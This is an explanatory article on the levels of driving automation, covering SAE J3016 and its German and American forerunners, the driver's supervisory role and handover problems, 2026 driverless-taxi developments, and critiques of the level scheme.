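# Self-driving cars and the handover of control: the levels of driving automation, the comparison with airline pilots, and drivers who trust the system too much

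## What changes for the driver when a car takes over part of the driving?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving in a road vehicle for minutes or hours at a stretch. It ranges from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, to driverless taxis. Many systems in private cars fall in between. They steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and correct them when they go wrong.

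The person behind the wheel is still the driver, but spends less time handling the car and more time watching a machine handle it. People often compare this to an airline pilot flying with the autopilot on. The safety engineer Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to making such a system safe is a human supervisor who can step in effectively when needed, and adds that this is "easier said than done".

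### The parts of driving

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards for vehicles. The document is best known for its scale of levels numbered 0 to 5, which is based on a description of driving itself.

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort, a division it borrowed from a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether to go, when, where and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding to overtake, choosing a speed or checking the mirrors. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator that keep a car in its lane, such as a small turn of the wheel when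 a gust catches the car. A practised driver makes most of these corrections without thinking.

The tactical and operational work together make up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task. Strategic choices fall outside it, so a navigation app that picks the route does none of the driving in this sense. The task has six parts:

- sideways control, by steering
- speed control, by accelerating and braking
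- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable to others, with lights, horn, signals and gestures

Monitoring and responding are so closely linked that engineers use one term for both, object and event detection and response. Drivers can do both without watching the road constantly. SAE International notes that drivers of ordinary cars glance away to tune the radio or read a sign, but still check the road often enough to drive competently.

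The most important distinction on the list is between controlling the car's motion and detecting events, because a machine can do the first with only a little of the second. To stay in its lane and keep its distance, a system needs to detect little more than the lane markings and the vehicle in front. It can do both jobs well for hours without being able to recognise a ladder lying in the road, so the driver still has to watch for such hazards.

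### One motorway trip

Suppose a driver is on a motorway between two cities, and switches on several kinds of automation in the car, one after another.

The oldest system is plain cruise control. The driver sets a speed, such as 110 km/h, and the car holds it, even when approaching a stationary queue. The driver only gets to rest their right foot. SAE International does not count plain cruise control as driving automation because the system does not respond to anything outside the car.

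Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and slows the car or speeds it up to keep a gap. The driver still steers and watches the road, but is now also supposed to keep checking the system, without waiting for an alert. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver notices in a curve that the system is no longer keeping its distance from the car in front, and brakes without having been warned.

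The driver then adds lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Steering and speed control together make partial automation, or Level 2. The driver's hands and feet now have little to do, and on some cars the driver may let go of the wheel. But *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The driver must still watch for anything the system misses, respond to it, and correct the system's mistakes.

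Supervising a partial system is demanding partly because the driver may get no warning when it makes a mistake. In the SAE definitions, a "system failure" is a malfunction, such as a broken camera, after which the system might display a message and switch itself off. The term excludes passing lapses that come from the limits of a partial system's design. If lane centring wanders for a moment where the markings split at an exit, the system may be working as designed, with no fault to report.

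Further on, traffic slows to a crawl, and the driver switches on a different kind of system. It performs the entire dynamic driving task in motorway jams, so the driver may stop watching the road. This is conditional automation, or Level 3, and it places one condition on the system and one on the driver.

The system is meant to drive only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances its makers designed it for. For a traffic-jam system, that might be slow traffic on a motorway with no junctions or crossings, in fair weather, with clear lane markings and no roadworks. The system also depends on a person to handle the fallback, meaning whatever has to happen when it fails or is about to leave its domain. When the jam clears, or the car approaches a crash scene the system cannot handle, the system issues a request to intervene. It should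 then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the controls and either drives on or brings the car to a safe stop.

A person in this position does not have to monitor anything but does have to be receptive. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having monitored it beforehand. The person can be reading, as long as the alert reliably gets through. Some events need a response even without an alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the person should feel it and take over, but nobody expects them to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. If the person does not respond to a request to take over, the car may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. That is hardly safe on a motorway, which is a reason to treat the handover as part of the system's safety.

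The last way to make the trip is in a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses the destination, a strategic decision, and does none of the driving. If something breaks, the taxi has to handle the fallback and reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder, parking and summoning help. If roadworks block the taxi, a remote assistant may send it a new path, but the automated driving system still does the steering and braking.

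In December 2026, the operational design domain would be a problem for this part of the trip. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has taken its cars off American freeways twice this year. In June, a recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), covered 3,871 of its driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

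Despite the fix, Waymo's cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, though the company said none involved a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had been offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. A domain is a claim about where a design works, and if the claim turns out to be wrong, a human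 supervisor may have to return to the car.

### Momentary help

Some familiar safety features don't count as driving automation, including automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car harder than many drivers would, and electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to prevent a skid. SAE International reserves the term for systems that perform part of the driving continuously, both while responding to events and between them. Emergency braking acts only for a moment in a dangerous situation, and the driver does all the driving before and after it.

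Buyers easily confuse lane keeping assistance with lane centring. Lane keeping assistance nudges a car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane, while lane centring steers all the time. A driver who mistakes the first for the second may expect the car to follow a bend that it will not follow. Only lane centring counts as driving automation, because lane keeping assistance is momentary. The current edition of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still excludes momentary help, based on the person's role rather than how advanced the equipment is. When an automated driving system does all the driving, emergency braking is part of that driving.

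### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, a term they used long before cars could steer themselves. A person sets goals for a machine, which uses its own sensors and motors to meet them. The person watches the results and steps in when the goals change or the machine goes wrong. Operators of power stations and chemical plants work this way for much of a shift. A motorway driver with partial automation does the same when they set a speed and a following distance, switch the system on, watch, and brake or steer if something is wrong.

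Supervising a car differs from supervising other automated systems because the driver may have very little time to react. At 110 km/h a car covers about thirty metres every second, so a driver who looks away for two seconds misses about sixty metres of road. The term "supervisor" fits conditional automation less well, because a person who is allowed to read until an alert sounds is on call rather than supervising. SAE International accordingly uses "supervise" only for drivers using Level 1 and Level 2 features.

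An aircraft autopilot also works under supervision, and it does less than many passengers imagine. It holds the height and heading that the crew selects, or follows a route that the crew has entered into the flight computer, while a companion system usually manages engine power. It can land the aircraft if the right equipment is on board and on the ground, but it does not normally perform the take-off. It does not taxi, communicate with air traffic control, or decide whether to fly round a storm or divert to another airport. It also does not watch for other aircraft. Controllers keep aircraft apart, and a separate system warns the crew of a possible collision. The pilots program the autopilot, check what it is doing and change its instructions throughout the flight.

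### What is on the road in late 2026

Hands-free motorway driving is reaching more cars. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that a Mercedes version is due in Germany at the end of the year. It will work at speeds up to 130 km/h, but the driver must always be ready to take over.

Other supervised systems follow a whole navigation route, including city streets. The best known is Tesla's, which is sold in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe it is sold as "Tesla Assisted Driving", after Germany objected to the original name (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Mercedes has a rival system that handles traffic lights and pedestrians, but the person in the driver's seat is still legally driving and has to pay attention (Hogan, *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist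 Pro*).

Two German carmakers are pulling back from conditional automation. BMW has left it off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* says Mercedes is also giving it up for now.

Driverless taxis are spreading. Motional and Uber started a new service in Las Vegas on 2 December, Waymo still operates on city streets, and the Chinese company Pony.ai had a worldwide fleet of 2,768 cars by the end of September (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

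Privately owned Teslas still need supervision. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company now hopes to change this in the second quarter of 2027, but only by adding owners' cars to its own taxi fleet within set zones.

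## How were the levels of driving automation drawn up?

SAE International published its levels in January 2014, after two government bodies had produced their own scales. A German research institute drew up one to work out how the law would treat cars that steer themselves. The US road-safety regulator drew up the other while advising states that had begun to pass laws on such cars. SAE's committee studied both scales and built mostly on the German one.

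### An undersea forerunner

In 1978, long before the levels of driving automation existed, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up a ten-level scale of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Driving researchers still cite that work, for example in *DEV* (2025), which proposes adapting a car's automation to the risks around it.

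The scale describes how much of a decision a person hands over to a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a list of options at level 2, a shorter list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides everything without involving the person.

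This works for an operator with time to read a list of options, but it fits driving badly. Lane centring would rank high on the scale because it constantly makes small steering corrections without waiting for approval, yet the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The later scales for cars are based instead on how the work is divided between the machine and the person.

### The German degrees of automation

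Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, known as BASt, set up a project group to work out where automated cars stood under German law. It published the group's report in 2012 and an English translation in 2013. Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, describe five degrees of automation, in a table dated September 2010:

- **Driver only:** the driver steers and controls the speed throughout the trip.
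- **Assisted:** the driver does one of these jobs and the system does the other, within certain limits.
- **Partial automation:** the system does both for a time, but the driver must monitor it permanently and be ready to take over at any moment.
- **High automation:** the driver need not monitor the system permanently, but must take over when prompted, after "a sufficient lead time".
- **Full automation:** the driver need not monitor the system, and if the driver ignores a prompt, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself.

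The group had to consider traffic law, which obliges a driver to control the vehicle and watch the road, and liability law, which determines who pays after a crash. To apply either, a lawyer needs to know what the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be doing. The group therefore sorted systems by what they could do and listed the tasks that each degree of automation left to the driver. For traffic law, the important boundary was between partial automation and high automation, under which the driver may stop watching the road. The group assessed partial automation separately against the duty of attention, and assessed high and full automation together.

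Partial automation had legal problems too. ECE Regulation 79, an international regulation on steering equipment, required automatic steering to switch off above 12 km/h (a limit of 10 km/h plus a 20 per cent margin). Carmakers could not have sold a partial system for motorway speeds without a change to that rule.

Gasser and colleagues treated speed as a separate dimension. A given degree of automation is technically easier at low speed because a slow car can stop sooner, and being stopped is relatively safe. This helps explain why carmakers first introduced conditional automation for traffic jams.

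Even the group's "full automation" worked only within specified limits, such as on motorways up to a certain speed. The group did not yet foresee a car that could handle public traffic in general, and cited a forecast that complete automation would not arrive before 2050. That may be why the German scale has no degree for complete automation.

### The American levels of 2013

NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* came out on 30 May 2013. Several American states had passed laws permitting self-driving cars under certain conditions, and states and companies had asked NHTSA how to test them safely on public highways. NHTSA responded with recommendations and a scale of five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

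At Level 1, one or more automated functions work independently. At Level 2, at least two work together, so the driver can have hands off the wheel and a foot off the pedals at the same time. The driver must still monitor the road, and the system may give up control without warning. At Level 3, the driver does not have to watch constantly but must be available to take over, with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". NHTSA's example was a car that recognises roadworks ahead and signals the driver to resume driving. At Level 4, the car drives for the entire trip, with or without anyone inside. At the time, NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver in the seat, ready to take control.

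NHTSA's scale counted electronic stability control as Level 1. The agency had already made it compulsory on new light vehicles from the 2011 model year, so every new car in America was at least Level 1, even if its driver did all the driving. The scale also had no clear place for a car that could handle a motorway without any human help but left the rest of the trip to its driver. Such a car needed less from the driver than Level 3 did, but could not complete the whole trip as Level 4 required.

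### SAE's six levels

Engineers usually refer to SAE's document by its number, J3016. A summary issued with the first edition, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, lists six levels, from "no automation" to "full automation". The first edition was only an information report, and it gave detailed definitions for just the top three levels, according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*. Later editions defined all six fully. As SAE International set them out in 2021, they divide the work as follows:

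| Level | Name | Who controls steering and speed? | Who watches and responds? | Who handles the fallback? | Limited conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Yes |
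| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

According to SAE International's 2016 edition, members of its task force reviewed the German and American documents and talked to the organisations behind them. They wanted a scheme that described functions without setting requirements, agreed with industry practice and earlier work, and that engineers, lawyers and journalists could all use. They decided that BASt's levels met these aims better, and "largely adopted" them.

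They objected that NHTSA had described its levels loosely, in language that mixed description with rules. They also objected that NHTSA had applied the levels to whole vehicles, when one vehicle can have several kinds of automation, and had included systems that act only for a moment, such as stability control.

SAE's main addition to the German scheme was a sixth level, for a system that can drive wherever a human driver could. The committee also defined more terms and explained the steps from one level to the next. Some of these terms had appeared earlier, such as "minimal risk condition", which BASt's English text used and SAE formally defined.

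The committee also changed the names of the levels, which makes older documents easy to misread. "High automation" in the German report still needs a driver on call, while in SAE's scheme it does not. "Full automation" in the German report corresponds to SAE's "high". Going by the definitions, the schemes line up roughly like this:

| SAE level | BASt degree | NHTSA level, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver only | 0, or 1 if the car has momentary help such as stability control |
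| 1, driver assistance | Assisted | 1, function-specific automation |
| 2, partial | Partial automation | 2, combined function automation |
| 3, conditional | High automation | 3, limited self-driving automation |
| 4, high | Full automation | 4, full self-driving automation, if the system can drive the whole trip; otherwise no clear match |
| 5, full | None | 4, full self-driving automation |

After SAE published its levels, the international association of carmakers, OICA, adopted the German levels, aligned them with SAE's in English and added a sixth level.

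### Adoption and revision

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking later said this made J3016 "the de facto global standard".

SAE International published its first revision the same month. It kept the names, numbers and basic distinctions, but clarified how Levels 0 to 2 differ and which systems the scheme covers. It largely replaced the term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". A driving mode was a type of driving, such as merging on to an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam. SAE later called the term imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that can limit a system.

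SAE International revised the document again in June 2018, keeping the same six levels and barely changing the statement of scope. It had also issued a consumer chart in 2016 to explain the levels to the public, and its *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) presents a redrawn version. The new chart used blue and green to separate features that need human supervision from those that do not.

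SAE worked on the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a joint group formed in 2018. SAE published its version on 30 April 2021, and ISO published a technically equivalent one that August. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main changes included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* also lists the name "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 among the changes.

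The remote-support terms distinguish a remote assistant, who only advises a driverless car, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes it from elsewhere. SAE International does not count remote driving as driving automation. The 2021 edition also allows a Level 3 vehicle to run with nobody in the driver's seat if a person elsewhere is ready to take over.

The 2016 and 2021 texts also differ in smaller ways. In 2016 a minimal risk condition was any condition that reduced the risk of a crash when a trip could not or should not be completed. By 2021 it had to be "a stable, stopped condition", so a damaged car still moving slowly has not reached one. SAE advised against the word "driverless" in 2016 because people misused it, but by 2021 it had defined the term "driverless operation".

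In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) review J3016's first ten years. They say it began as a shared vocabulary for a technical field, then expanded to cover human roles, and later fleets of vehicles and remote assistance centres.

A further revision of the text that ISO shares with SAE International has been under way since August 2023, but in September 2026 ISO's 2021 version was still current and under review.

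### Five yes-or-no questions

To find the level of a feature, such as adaptive cruise control or automatic parking, one can work through the criteria that SAE International lists, in order:

1. Does the system continuously control either the steering or the speed? If it does neither, the feature is Level 0.
2. Does it control both at the same time? If not, the feature is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding that the driving requires? If not, the feature is Level 2.
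4. Does it also handle the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, the feature is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, the feature is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

Stability control is level 0 on the SAE scale because it acts only for a moment. Lane centring is level 1 because it steers continuously but doesn't control speed. Combining it with adaptive cruise control, which does, makes a level 2 system. It isn't level 3 because the driver still has to watch for hazards.

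The manufacturer determines a feature's level, because SAE considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would settle it. The level reflects how the manufacturer designed the feature to work and what it expects of the user. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. Similarly, a system designed for Level 5 stays Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle.

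SAE does not allow fractional levels, such as Level 2.5, and does not intend the numbers to rank quality or technical difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather would be much harder to build. A proper description of a feature therefore includes its domain as well as its level.

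### One car at several levels

SAE International gives the example of a single car with features at four different levels. Suppose its owner drives it to a shopping centre in another city. On the way out of town, none of these features is switched on, so the car is operating at Level 0.

When a driver turns on adaptive cruise control on a main road, the system controls the speed while the driver steers. This is Level 1 because the system handles only one of those two tasks.

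On the motorway, the owner switches to a hands-free feature that also steers. It passes the first two questions, but the owner has to watch for anything it misses, so it is Level 2. Letting go of the wheel doesn't change the level, because none of SAE's questions is about the driver's hands. NHTSA, however, had used free hands and feet to distinguish its own Level 2 in 2013.

Traffic then thickens, and the owner turns on a traffic-jam feature that does all the watching and responding on the motorway, so the answer to the third question is yes. The owner has to take over when the jam clears, so the answer to the fourth question is no, and the feature is Level 3. While it is driving, SAE calls the owner a "fallback-ready user" rather than the driver.

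At a shopping centre, a car's owner gets out and sends the car to find a parking space. The valet feature handles the whole manoeuvre and any fallback without help. It is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it works only in and around a designated car park.

Only some automatic parking is Level 4. Systems that steer into a space while the driver works the pedals are Level 1. Others let the driver stand outside and hold down a button on the key while the car steers and brakes. These are Level 2, because the person holding the button counts as a remote driver and must notice if, say, a dog runs into the car's path, then release the button to stop the car.

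The car in this example has no single level, because its level at any moment depends on which feature is engaged. A taxi built to operate only without a driver has the same level as its automation system.

### From Level 2 to Level 3: the duty to watch ends

In 2014 SAE International called the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a "key distinction" and divided its summary table there. From Level 3 up, the system monitored the driving environment instead of a human. The two levels can look much the same to the driver, because the car steers and controls its speed in both.

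At Level 2 the driver decides whether the feature suits the road. If the driver is to stop watching, the system must be able to detect its own limits, a requirement Gasser and colleagues had already included in their definition of high automation. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 3 system must switch on only within its domain and keep checking that it is still inside.

Checking whether a car is still within its domain takes some judgement. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system can keep going by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. If they disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

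None of the three schemes sets an exact amount of notice that the person should get. BASt's group referred to a sufficient lead time, NHTSA to a comfortable transition, and SAE to at least several seconds. How long people actually need has to be measured in experiments.

At Level 3, the person must still be qualified and able to drive, and in an ordinary car they must stay in the driver's seat. Someone who falls asleep there is misusing the system, but the feature is still Level 3 and the sleeper is, by definition, still responsible for the fallback.

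### From Level 3 to Level 4: the duty to take over ends

Some Level 3 systems can bring the car to a safe stop without help, for instance where there is a clear hard shoulder. A system that would need a person where there is no shoulder is still Level 3. A Level 4 system must be able to handle the fallback every time one is needed within its domain. SAE allows for rare catastrophes, such as a complete loss of power, in which even a Level 4 car may only be able to stop where it is.

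A Level 4 feature may still alert the person in the driver's seat to take over, although that person is a passenger while the feature is engaged. For example, a feature that works only on motorways can alert them near the exit to drive the rest of the trip. If they are asleep, the feature brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International does not call this alert a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on anyone responding to it.

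This also affects who has the final say over the controls. A Level 3 system must hand over as soon as the person asks, because the person may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor, such as broken suspension. A Level 4 system may delay. In a tight bend, it might hand over gradually as the person begins to steer. In a fast, closely spaced convoy, it might keep control until the car has left the convoy, since a human may not be able to drive safely with such small gaps. Some Level 4 vehicles have no controls for a person to use.

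A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could. It could still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, and it could be restricted to one country for legal or business reasons and still be Level 5. A taxi confined to a city centre is not Level 5, however well it drives there. SAE International points out that the distinction matters most to people who cannot drive, because only a Level 5 vehicle could take them everywhere a driver can go in an ordinary car.

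## What do the levels fail to tell us?

A level describes how a carmaker intends to divide the driving between a system and a person. It does not show how well the system drives, how often it makes mistakes, or whether the person is watching. SAE International acknowledges most of these limits in its standard, so much of the criticism concerns what happens when carmakers, regulators and buyers read more into the levels than their definitions contain.

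### Intended roles and actual behaviour

SAE International bases the levels on the "expected role" of the person and the system, which may differ from what they actually do. Its example is a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road, but who "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it".

It makes sense to define a car's level independently of whether its driver is paying attention. If the level rose whenever a driver looked down at a phone, the driver's duty to watch would disappear when it mattered most. But this also means that safety researchers can't tell from the number of Level 2 cars on the road how many of their drivers are supervising them.

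An outsider cannot work out the level by watching the car. Suppose two cars drive the same route for a week without a mistake. One maker tells its customers to watch the road, and the other tells them they may read. The first car is using a Level 2 feature and the second a feature of at least Level 3, although they have behaved identically. Under the SAE definitions, the roles of the driver and the system depend on both the design and the instructions to the user, which are in the owner's manual.

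A test drive also reveals little about rare mistakes. If a system makes a serious error once every 50,000 kilometres on average, someone who tries it for 500 kilometres has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing none. The maker knows far more about such errors from development and testing.

The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* correctly objects that nobody enforces the levels, so companies interpret them as they please. SAE International never set out to enforce them. It describes the use of its standard as entirely voluntary and says that the standard imposes no requirements. According to SAE, it would be wrong to call a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it fell short of the definition of Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the combination of a level and an operational design domain as a promise from the developer to the public, but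 someone other than SAE has to hold the developer to it.

### A very capable Level 2 system

A maker can also promise less than its system could do. Each level sets only minimum capabilities, so a system that stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and gives way to pedestrians is still Level 2 if the maker expects the driver to watch for whatever it misses.

Level 2 covers both a motorway system that needs correcting every few minutes and a city system that needs correcting once a month. Supervising the city system is a very different job because the driver has to stay ready through weeks when nothing goes wrong.

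The level alone doesn't show what the person in the car has to do. A prototype driverless taxi counts as Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. That driver does much the same job as the owner of a capable Level 2 car, while the person in an ordinary Level 4 car is a passenger.

If a regulator writes rules that apply only from Level 3 upwards, a carmaker can avoid them by telling its customers to keep watching the road. That instruction also leaves the driver responsible for catching the system's errors. SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal", so a system's level does not by itself settle who is to blame for a crash.

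### Numbers that look like a ladder

SAE International classes its levels of driving automation as nominal rather than ordinal, and does not accept their use to rank systems. Nominal numbers only label things, as bus route numbers do, whereas ordinal numbers put them in order, as places in a race do.

That is only half convincing. The levels do have an order, because the system does more of the work at each level from 1 to 4, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can operate. SAE's text refers to "the lower two levels" and "the upper three levels", and lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its additions to the German scheme. It would be fairer to say that the levels rank systems by how much of the driving their makers expect them to do. They do not rank difficulty, safety or usefulness, though a reader who sees the numbers 0 to 5 will easily assume that they do.

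Social scientists who have interviewed developers of the technology object that the levels make full automation look like the natural goal, and progress look like handing more of the driving to the machine. They argue that this draws attention away from arrangements in which people and machines cooperate, and from changes to roads that might make automation work better. The levels also make Level 3 look like an easier step on the way to Level 4, although the handover to a person can make Level 3 harder to design safely than Level 4.

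Critics also argue that a level leaves out much of what matters about a system. Developers have used "Level 4" both for Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and for slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow airport, which have little in common. Every real system depends on particular roads, weather and behaviour by other road users, so the critics would rather start from those conditions than from a level.

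SAE International could reply that a level should always be stated with its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. But it concedes that this domain is independent of who does the driving, and that the levels combine the two "for simplicity". In everyday use, people tend to mention the level without the domain.

### "Level 2+"

Carmakers and their suppliers have filled some of the gaps with their own labels. The best known is "Level 2+". Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who run the driver-assistance company Mobileye, say in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that their company coined the term. They use it for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road.

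SAE does not define the term, and its standard rejects both qualified and fractional levels because they blur the division of roles that each level is supposed to make clear. For example, the plus sign may indicate that the car has better sensors or works on more roads, but it can also lead buyers to think, wrongly, that the driver has less watching to do. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves say that people usually misclassify these systems as Level 3 or 4.

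SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver, cars whose occupant is not driving, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving.

### A missing level between 3 and 4

A more technical objection concerns what a Level 3 car should do when the person does not respond to a request to intervene. Inagaki (2018), of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, compares four designs, using an analysis he carried out with Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 undersea scale:

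- **Fixed deadline:** the system asks the driver to take over within a set number of seconds, then switches off whether or not the driver has done so.
- **Confirmed handover:** the system switches off only once it detects that the driver is driving. Otherwise it keeps control and heads for a minimal risk condition.
- **Veto:** the driver can refuse, and the system then heads for a minimal risk condition. If the driver does nothing, it switches off at the deadline.
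- **Immediate handover:** the system tells the driver to take over at once and switches off straight away.

Suppose the driver takes over in time for 90 out of 100 requests under each of the first three designs. With a fixed deadline, the other ten requests end with nobody in control of a moving car. With a veto, if the driver uses it in four of those ten cases, six cars are left uncontrolled. With a confirmed handover, no cars are left uncontrolled. The immediate design does worst, because fewer drivers respond in time and those who do have to rush.

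Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit of a fallback by the system, and *c* the harm from a car that nobody controls. The expected value of the fixed deadline is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and that of the confirmed handover is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The confirmed handover's value is larger by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the driver might fail to respond.

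Inagaki reads SAE's 2016 edition as implying the fixed deadline, and concludes that Level 3 in that form is not a sensible goal. The confirmed handover is better, but it doesn't fit Level 3, where the person has to perform the fallback, or Level 4, where nobody expects the person to respond. He therefore argues that SAE's list was missing a level. The 2014 edition had covered the confirmed handover under "high automation".

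The calculation assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond under the first three designs. A driver who knows that the car will stop itself if necessary might be slower to put down a book. But the ranking of the first two designs would change only if many more drivers failed to respond and a human takeover was much better than an automatic stop.

SAE International's 2021 text partly answers the objection by allowing a Level 3 car to stop itself if the person does not respond. The text therefore permits Inagaki's preferred design but does not require it, so a buyer cannot tell from the "Level 3" label what the car will do if the person behind the wheel has fainted.

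### Levels as a research tool

Researchers who study how people work with machines have a separate dispute about levels of automation in general. They had hoped the level would let a designer predict how well people would perform, how hard they would have to work and how well they would understand the situation. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) proposes adding such predictions to SAE's levels, both for normal driving and for when things go wrong.

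In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the degree of automation can predict how well people perform. They re-examined a 2014 analysis of 18 pooled experiments, which had found that it could. Most of the experiments were laboratory tasks, and only four used anyone other than students. In those four, ten of the twelve correlations between the degree of automation and an outcome were zero. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, task performance and workload were unrelated to the degree of automation, but the operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased.

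Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method ranked outcomes by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. An experiment too small to detect a difference would also score zero. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that evidence from skilled work is limited, but they have not shown that the level of automation has no effect.

They also point to aviation, where several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, then dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in many combinations, which do not form a single scale. Sheridan has become sceptical too. EE World quotes him as saying that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

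This dispute is a smaller problem for SAE's levels than for the older research programme, because SAE does not claim to predict how drivers will behave. But it does weaken the case for treating a level as a measure of safety. A designer who knows only that a system is Level 2 still has to run experiments to find out whether people can supervise it.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

Defenders of the levels say they were meant to give people common terms. SAE International says their uses include clarifying the person's role, settling which systems a law covers, and saving time in discussion. Eley and colleagues credit the SAE standard with helping the field learn, but note that it does not easily accommodate "hybrid visions" of driving automation.

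This is a good reply to critics who want the levels to measure safety or predict behaviour, but a weaker one to complaints about public confusion, because SAE also wanted its terms to be useful in "media, and public discourse". By that standard the results have been poor. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99 per cent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to SAE to complain of "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. The carmakers wanted clearer supporting material and possibly changes to the standard, but did not ask SAE to abandon it.

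### Alternatives and a hard case

SAE's Level 2 includes systems that drive through a city, handle traffic lights and junctions, and let the driver take their hands off the wheel, but need the driver to watch at all times. It also includes much simpler motorway systems. Several organisations have instead proposed categories based on what the person has to do.

BASt, the German research institute whose degrees of automation SAE adapted, now uses three modes to explain automation to the public. According to its *User communication*, the driver in "assisted mode" must constantly monitor the system and the surroundings, "irrespective of the extent of support". The city system clearly belongs in this mode, however well it drives. In "automated mode" the driver can do other things but must stay receptive to a request to take over. In "autonomous mode" everyone on board is a passenger.

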